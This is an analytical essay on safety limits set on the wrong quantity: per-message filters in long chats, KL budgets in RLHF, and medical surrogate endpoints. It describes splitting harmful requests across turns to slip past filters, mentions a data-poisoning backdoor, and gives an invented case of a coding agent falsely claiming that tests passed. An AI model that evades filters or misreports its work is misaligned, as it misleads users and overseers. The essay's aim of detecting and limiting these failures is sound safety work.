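OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may respond correctly when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The statement includes no failure rates, so it doesn't show how fast reliability falls.

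OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe content was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds. This should help with individual outputs that the filter ought to have blocked. It would help less with a reply that is harmful only because of what the user said an hour earlier, if the classifier doesn't see the earlier message.

### What OpenAI changed

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Its compliance with the desired behavior on suicide-related prompts had risen from 77% to 91%. The 95% figure covers conversations chosen for their difficulty, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary long conversations go wrong.

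OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a change in which a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes to interpret an ambiguous request in light of what the person said before, even in another chat. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs within a single conversation.

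The table shows how much the rate of safe responses improved in OpenAI's tests, which simulated high-risk situations.

| Type of risk | One long conversation | Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

These are substantial gains on the problem OpenAI had acknowledged, but the company doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with unsafe responses.

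### Scoring messages or whole conversations

Several studies from 2026 test whether a model's safety on single messages predicts its safety in conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* scores models on isolated requests and on continuing conversations about risks to young people. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the two sets of average scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. But the order changed considerably for some models:

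| Model | Rank on single requests | Rank in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 6 | 1 |

A developer who used the single-request ranking to choose between DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GLM-4-32B would pick the model that did worse in conversation. The study groups its single requests by subject and its conversations by the way risk develops, so length may not explain all of the difference.

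*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that most tests that use conversations keep them short, commonly three to ten turns. The study ran much longer conversations and repeated them with 50 random seeds, because a model can respond differently each time. It found that safety on the first turn did not reliably predict later behavior.

Message scores can still be accurate on average. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a language model to score chatbots on whole mental health conversations and on each reply, judged with only the user message before it. The average of the reply scores closely tracked the conversation score. Scoring each reply also showed where in a conversation the risk arose, which a single overall score can't show.

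That agreement is reassuring for a developer comparing chatbots, but less so for one running a filter. A filter has to decide about each reply, and the study's reply scores don't account for how earlier messages change a reply's meaning, a limitation stated in the paper. Averages can also agree closely across many conversations even when the scores are wrong for the few in which context matters most.

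People can also split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that every message can then stay below the filter's threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Its test set matches unsafe conversations with harmless ones, all with eight user messages, so a monitor can't score well just by treating long conversations as suspicious.

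### The costs of limiting exposure

Exposure measures come too late to replace a filter. YouTube waits 14 days after a quarter ends before it finalizes the reviewers' decisions, and the resulting estimate covers the whole platform without identifying the violating videos outside the sample. A platform can use this estimate to decide whether its filter's threshold is strict enough, but it still needs the filter to act on each video.

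A platform could limit exposure more directly by capping the views a video can get before someone reviews it. With a cap of 1,000 views per video, 10,000 violating videos that passed the filter could get at most 10 million views before review. The cap would hold however poor the classifier was, but it would also slow the spread of harmless videos, including urgent news, and require enough reviewers to keep up.

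False alarms add up over a conversation just as missed harms do. If a filter interrupts one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless conversations with 200 replies. Scoring the whole conversation once avoids this accumulation, but most flagged conversations may still be harmless because dangerous ones are rare.

Offering someone a helpline number by mistake does little harm, but banning them or calling the police by mistake can do a lot. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and might refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety*, also from OpenAI, adds that people can appeal enforcement decisions. Even after years of moderation work,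 Meta estimates its enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 12 is a mistake.

Measuring exposure is more intrusive in private conversations than on YouTube, where most people expect strangers to see what they post. To estimate how often long conversations become harmful, a developer needs people or another model to read a sample of them in full. Users discussing their health or relationships may object to this even if the purpose is safety.

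Reading the history also takes more computation. A monitor that rereads the full history to score each of 200 messages has to read 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 messages instead of 200. The mental health study left this kind of scoring for future work, partly for this reason.

OpenAI's safety summaries reduce both problems by keeping a short note for a limited time instead of making ChatGPT reread every old conversation. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone with undue suspicion in a later conversation. Deleting notes sooner would limit that harm and protect privacy, but ChatGPT would be more likely to miss a risk that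 develops over months.

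## How to tell when a limit is on the wrong quantity

An output filter that scores one message at a time has the same weakness as a PPO clip that checks one token at a time. Both limit individual messages or tokens, while harm builds up over the whole conversation and error over the whole sequence. The table compares the eight cases.

| Limited quantity | Target quantity | What breaks the link | Repair and its cost | Kind of break |
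|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | Drift in behavior, damage from reward errors | Averaging the log ratio gives rare events little weight | Cap the ratio for whole responses; this also blocks good new behavior | Summary |
| KL estimate in the training code | KL(π ‖ π₀) | The estimate has the right value but the wrong gradient | K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss; almost free | Estimate |
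| KL divergence from an imitation of people | Distance from people | The imitation sometimes does what people never do | An imitator that asks for help; many requests, and no faithful version for large models | Reference |
| Differences in action probabilities | Differences in outcomes | Similar actions can lead to very different situations | Limit occupancy; the developer must run the policy and train a discriminator | Stage |
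| Importance ratio of each sampled token | Reliability of the training signal | One token reveals little about the distribution, and small changes multiply | Limit the divergence at each token and over the text so far; more computation, and still no useful guarantee | Estimate and unit |
| Average cost | Serious harm | Safe episodes offset harmful ones | Penalize every unsafe response or the worst fraction; more data, and sometimes much less reward | Summary |
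| Classifier score of each training document | What the model learns | The score describes the text, not what it teaches | Filter single tokens, use a stricter threshold and test the trained model; some useful text is lost | Stage |
| Classifier score of each output | Exposure | Views and messages add up | Sample views and score whole conversations; delay, reviewers' time and less privacy | Unit |

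A limit has the wrong unit when it applies to each token or message but the harm builds up over an episode. It has the wrong summary when it limits an average but the harm comes from rare, extreme cases. It has the wrong reference when it measures distance from a stand-in, such as an imitation of people. It has the wrong estimate when the code controls a different quantity from the one the developer intended. It is at the wrong stage when it applies early in a chain of causes, such as to a document's score, but the developer cares about a later result, such as what the model learns.

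Fixing one problem with a safety limit rarely fixes another. HC-RLHF gives developers a reliable estimate of average cost, but a model can pass the test with nearly half its responses unsafe, because the test limits the average cost rather than the share of unsafe responses.

Some limits are wrong in two ways, so a developer may fix one problem and overlook the other. The clip on importance ratios poorly estimates how far the distribution has moved, and it also applies to the wrong unit. DPPO improved the estimate, and CPPO, which also has a budget for the text so far, outperformed DPPO in tests by Mao and colleagues. A KL budget measured from an imitation of people has the wrong reference, and setting it per token also makes the unit wrong. When Cohen and colleagues halved the budget per token but kept the total at 20 nats, their silent teacher became more silent. An occupancy limit applies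 at the right stage but may still have the wrong reference, since the base policy was itself an imitation in three of the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A trial that measures deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumor size.

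In one well-known failure, doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats from the heart's lower chambers to save lives, because patients with these extra beats are more likely to die of heart disease. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested this by randomly assigning heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo, enrolling only those whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 assigned to a placebo. The drugs should have prevented deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but there were 43 such deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

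Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes it as a case where a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, but makes the outcome worse.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. In practice, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and among patients with the same surrogate history, the outcome must not depend on the treatment:

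P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The heart drugs did not meet this condition. If they had affected survival only through the extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant less risk, fewer patients in the drug group should have died. The drugs must have affected survival in some other way that the trial did not identify.

In machine learning, the treatment is the training method, the surrogate is the limited quantity Z, and the outcome is the target quantity Q. Prentice's condition requires models with the same Z to carry the same risk, however developers trained them. KL divergence fails this condition because a model can diverge from the reference model by 0.082 nats either by wording its answers slightly differently or by raising the probability of a harm from one in a million to 1%.

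Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a KL limit that prevents harm with one reward model may not prevent it with another.

The condition is hard to meet even for a sensible surrogate. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening programs. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but also narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death is the same whether or not she was screened. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic, and Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often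 a surrogate could meet it.

Later researchers asked whether, across many trials, the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that a correlation among patients cannot answer this question. In the 12 breast cancer trials it discusses, patients with no detectable cancer left after drug treatment had less than half the rate of later relapse or death of the other patients. But a treatment's effect on how many patients reached this state explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. One possible reason is that patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, whatever the treatment.

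The evidence on KL divergence has the same two levels. Khan and colleagues found that training methods with higher KL divergence were followed by more forgetting, which is like a correlation among patients. Elcock and colleagues changed the strength of the KL penalty and measured how behavior changed, which is closer to comparing treatments.

Surrogates are probably less reliable in machine learning than in medicine. Training adjusts a model thousands of times to satisfy any limit that binds, whereas nobody adjusts a drug that many times until it scores well on a surrogate.

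### Look for a counterexample

A developer can look for a mismatch with five tests, and the cheapest needs only pen and paper. The developer writes down the claim behind the limit, that Q ≤ q for every system with Z ≤ z, and tries to construct a system that breaks it. Each kind of break suggests a place to start:

- Unit: make the largest allowed change at every step, always in the same direction.
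- Summary: put all the harm into one rare episode.
- Reference: find something the stand-in sometimes does and the original never does.
- Estimate: find two systems with the same estimate but different true values.
- Stage: find an item with a perfect score that still causes harm, like a list of numbers that passes on a hidden trait.

Li and colleagues proved by counterexample that capping the average divergence doesn't cap the maximum. Their two policies differ by 1 nat in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else, so the average divergence is only p nats.

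A counterexample can be a false alarm if training would never produce it. The error bound of 1,677 for long responses allows disastrous updates, yet developers have trained many good models with PPO. Failing to find a counterexample also doesn't show that none exists. Finally, the test can't detect a bug in the code, since the written claim may be true of KL divergence while the code limits something else.

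### Measure the target separately

A developer who can measure the target, even roughly, should check whether it stays in range when the limit holds. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the Safe RLHF models met their average-cost limit, but GPT-4o judged about half of their responses to other prompts unsafe.

A better design measures both quantities on the same cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, shows that a guardrail can score perfectly on a proxy label while its accuracy at predicting real behavior lies anywhere within a range. Measuring the gap requires paired observations.

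The second measurement should also rely on different clues from the first. The paper's example is AVClass, a tool that uses antivirus labels to sort malicious software into families. It was much less accurate on a dataset whose labels came from expert threat reports, although the datasets differed in other ways too.

A faulty measurement can cause a false alarm. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which the new version of a system has a true success rate 2 percentage points higher than the old one's. The language model judging the answers recognizes good ones 3 percentage points less often when they come from the new version. As a result, the measured success rate falls by 0.25 percentage points, and judging more answers makes that figure more precise without correcting it.

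This test can miss rare harms. If a developer checks 3,000 responses and finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. The test also covers only the harms the developer thought to measure.

### Tighten the limit

If the limit controls the target, tightening it should reduce the target. Shah and colleagues point out that a KL penalty with K1 in the loss should act like no penalty, however strong it is. It therefore fails this test. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, stricter limits removed nearly all the reward without making the worst episodes safe. By contrast, Elcock and colleagues' strongest KL penalty halved the average change in behavior.

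Passing the test is weak evidence if the stricter limit stops the model from learning. A model that can't change can't get worse, so almost any limit on change passes at its strictest setting. A fairer test compares the limit with another way of training less, such as stopping early, at the same level of reward.

A developer may also see no response even when the limit is on the right quantity, because the limit is not binding or noise hides the effect. In one of Schultzberg's examples, changes in a proxy explain 60% of the variation in the outcome, but measurement error reduces the apparent figure to 24%.

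Pooling results from different kinds of change can make a proxy appear to predict the outcome when it doesn't. Schultzberg constructs two groups in which the proxy and the outcome are unrelated within each group, but combining them gives an R² of 0.81. A developer should therefore test the proxy separately for each training method.

### Lengthen the episodes or enlarge the data

Developers can often tell that a limit uses the wrong unit by keeping the limit fixed and increasing the scale. For example, a fixed cap on the share of poisoned text could have stopped Souly and colleagues' backdoor in their smallest model but not in their largest.

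Longer episodes can cause a false alarm because they give even an unchanged model more chances to fail. The developer should therefore also run the reference model at the new length and compare the results.

The test can't detect a mismatch that is equally bad at every scale. For example, safe responses with negative costs can offset unsafe ones just as well in a sample of a million as in a sample of 100.

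### See where the allowance goes

A developer can check which tokens or episodes use the amount a limit allows, such as 10 nats per response. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but nearly three-quarters of that cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token distributions of language models trained on mathematics with those of the original models. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the distribution had hardly changed at more than 98% of positions. In another, trained without a KL penalty and with a looser clip, the figure was still over 83%. Changes were larger on average near the start of a response and, to a lesser degree, near the end.

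In the next experiment, the original model wrote solutions, but the next token came from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With the first model, replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per response, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%. Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable, so a person reading the text might not have noticed the ones that mattered.

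An average over all tokens is a poor measure of changes this concentrated. But concentration alone doesn't indicate harm, since the few changed tokens here made the model better at mathematics. The test can also miss a harmful change that uses very little of the budget. For example, raising the probability of an event from one in a million to 1% uses less than 1% of a 10-nat budget.

### An invented run

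Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and limits its average KL divergence from the reference model to 0.02 nats per token. The developer chose this limit when responses were 500 tokens long. Responses are now 5,000 tokens long, so the total allowance has grown from 10 nats to 100. One aim is to keep the agent from reporting that its code passed tests it never ran.

The developer starts by looking for an unwanted behavior that the limit allows. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, training can make a behavior certain if the reference model shows it once in 22,000 responses. Under a limit of 100 nats, training can do the same for a behavior that appears once in 10⁴³ responses, so the limit no longer rules out any behavior of practical interest.

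The original limit was already weak. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a bound on how much a model's variety can change, measured by how similar two of its responses to the same prompt are on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is at most

√(length × KL per token),

which is 3.2 for 500 tokens and 10 for 5,000. Since the change can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound is informative only below 1 nat in total. At 0.02 nats per token, that means responses of fewer than 50 tokens.

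Next, the developer measures false test reports in 10,000 responses from each model. The developer also trains a version with a limit ten times as strict, which brings the total back to 10 nats.

| Response length | Limit per token | Total allowance | False reports, reference model | False reports, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.02 nats | 10 nats | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.02 nats | 100 nats | 1% | 4% |
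| 5,000 tokens | 0.002 nats | 10 nats | 1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the trained model's false reports are 40 times as common on the longer tasks as on the shorter ones. The reference model's are ten times as common, so some of the rise comes from task length. On the longer tasks, the trained model makes four times as many false reports as the reference model. At 500 tokens the two rates look equal, but each is based on only about ten cases, too few to rule out a twofold difference.

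Tightening the limit barely helped. The last two rows differ by about 50 cases in 10,000, which could be chance. This is because even the stricter limit allows almost 400 times the 0.026 nats that the event formula gives as the minimum for raising the rate from 1% to 4%. The per-token limit uses the wrong unit, but correcting the unit isn't enough, because KL divergence is also the wrong measure of this harm.

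Finally, the developer checks which tokens use up the allowance. In 5% of the long responses, the agent has not run any tests before writing its report. In those cases, the reference model claims that the tests passed 20% of the time, and the trained model does so 80% of the time. If a single token determines whether the report makes this claim, the KL divergence at that token is 0.83 nats, over 40 times the per-token limit. But because these cases are uncommon, the token adds only 0.04 nats to the average for a whole response. A developer who ranked token positions by their average contribution would probably miss the problem, but grouping responses by whether any tests had run would reveal it.

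Capping every token at 0.02 nats, instead of limiting the average, would keep the false claim at about 28% in these cases. But training could still make the claim more likely by spreading the change over earlier tokens. It would be more direct to compare each report with the log of commands and penalize false ones. That would catch only this kind of dishonesty, so the developer would still have a reason to keep a KL limit for harms that nobody has listed.

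### Finding where a proxy stops working

Even a good proxy may be reliable only up to a point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tried to find that point and use it as a limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question.

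When a model was trained on either of two scores alone, a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. The score at which quality began to fall is called a proxy point. Because the two scores were correlated, the best combination of values differed from the proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues' best method held both scores at their proxy points while keeping the model as close as possible to the original, and it beat ordinary PPO. Setting the limits 10% lower gave faster early progress but a worse final result. Setting them 10% higher also did worse, because training pushed the scores past the range where they were useful. Another method that only kept the scores from rising above their proxy points did less well, which the team attributes to unstable training.

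This approach requires some access to the target, which developers often lack. In these experiments, the measure of quality was an average of other automatic scores, so the proxy points show where one set of proxies stopped agreeing with another. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. A search that adjusted the limits during a single, longer run also worked well, but Moskovitz and colleagues caution that it may have started near a good answer because there were only two scores.

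### When the limited quantity is still the right choice

Sometimes the harm a limit is meant to prevent is too rare to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million responses, a developer needs about 3 million responses with no cases of it. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 50,000 hours. A KL limit is a weak safeguard against such a harm, but it takes little effort to apply and doesn't require the developer to know what the harm is.

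It may also take too long to measure the target. For one type of early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. Treatment effects on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival, so using the earlier measure could halve the length of a trial. Similarly, developers have to filter training data before there is a model to test, and filter outputs before anyone knows how many people will see a video.

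A developer can also keep a proxy when a mathematical result links it to the target. For example, a quantilizer's cap on probability ratios is good enough if the reference model does very little harm. The proxy may also be adequate when failures do little damage and are easy to see, as when a poor trust region makes training collapse.

Moving a limit to the right quantity may not be worth the extra work if the improvement is small. When Laidlaw and colleagues limited occupancy instead of actions, results improved a lot in the insulin simulation but only slightly in the traffic simulation.

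A proxy shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision when nobody has tested its link to the outcome. Schultzberg illustrates this with 183 experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. After correction for noise, changes in the score explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks, which isn't surprising, since a clear headline need not be tempting. Under Schultzberg's decision rule, a headline could be approved without a live test only if its score rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test.

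The link between a measured quantity and the outcome it stands in for can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report that treatment effects on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in survival effects in early trials. The figure was 46% in a later analysis, after more treatments had become available for patients whose cancer had progressed.

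Relying on a proxy can hide this kind of change. If a developer releases every update that scores well without measuring its effect on users, it gets no new data on whether good scores still lead to good outcomes. Schultzberg recommends measuring the real outcome for a random share of those updates. YouTube does something similar when its reviewers check views that the classifier rates as low-risk.
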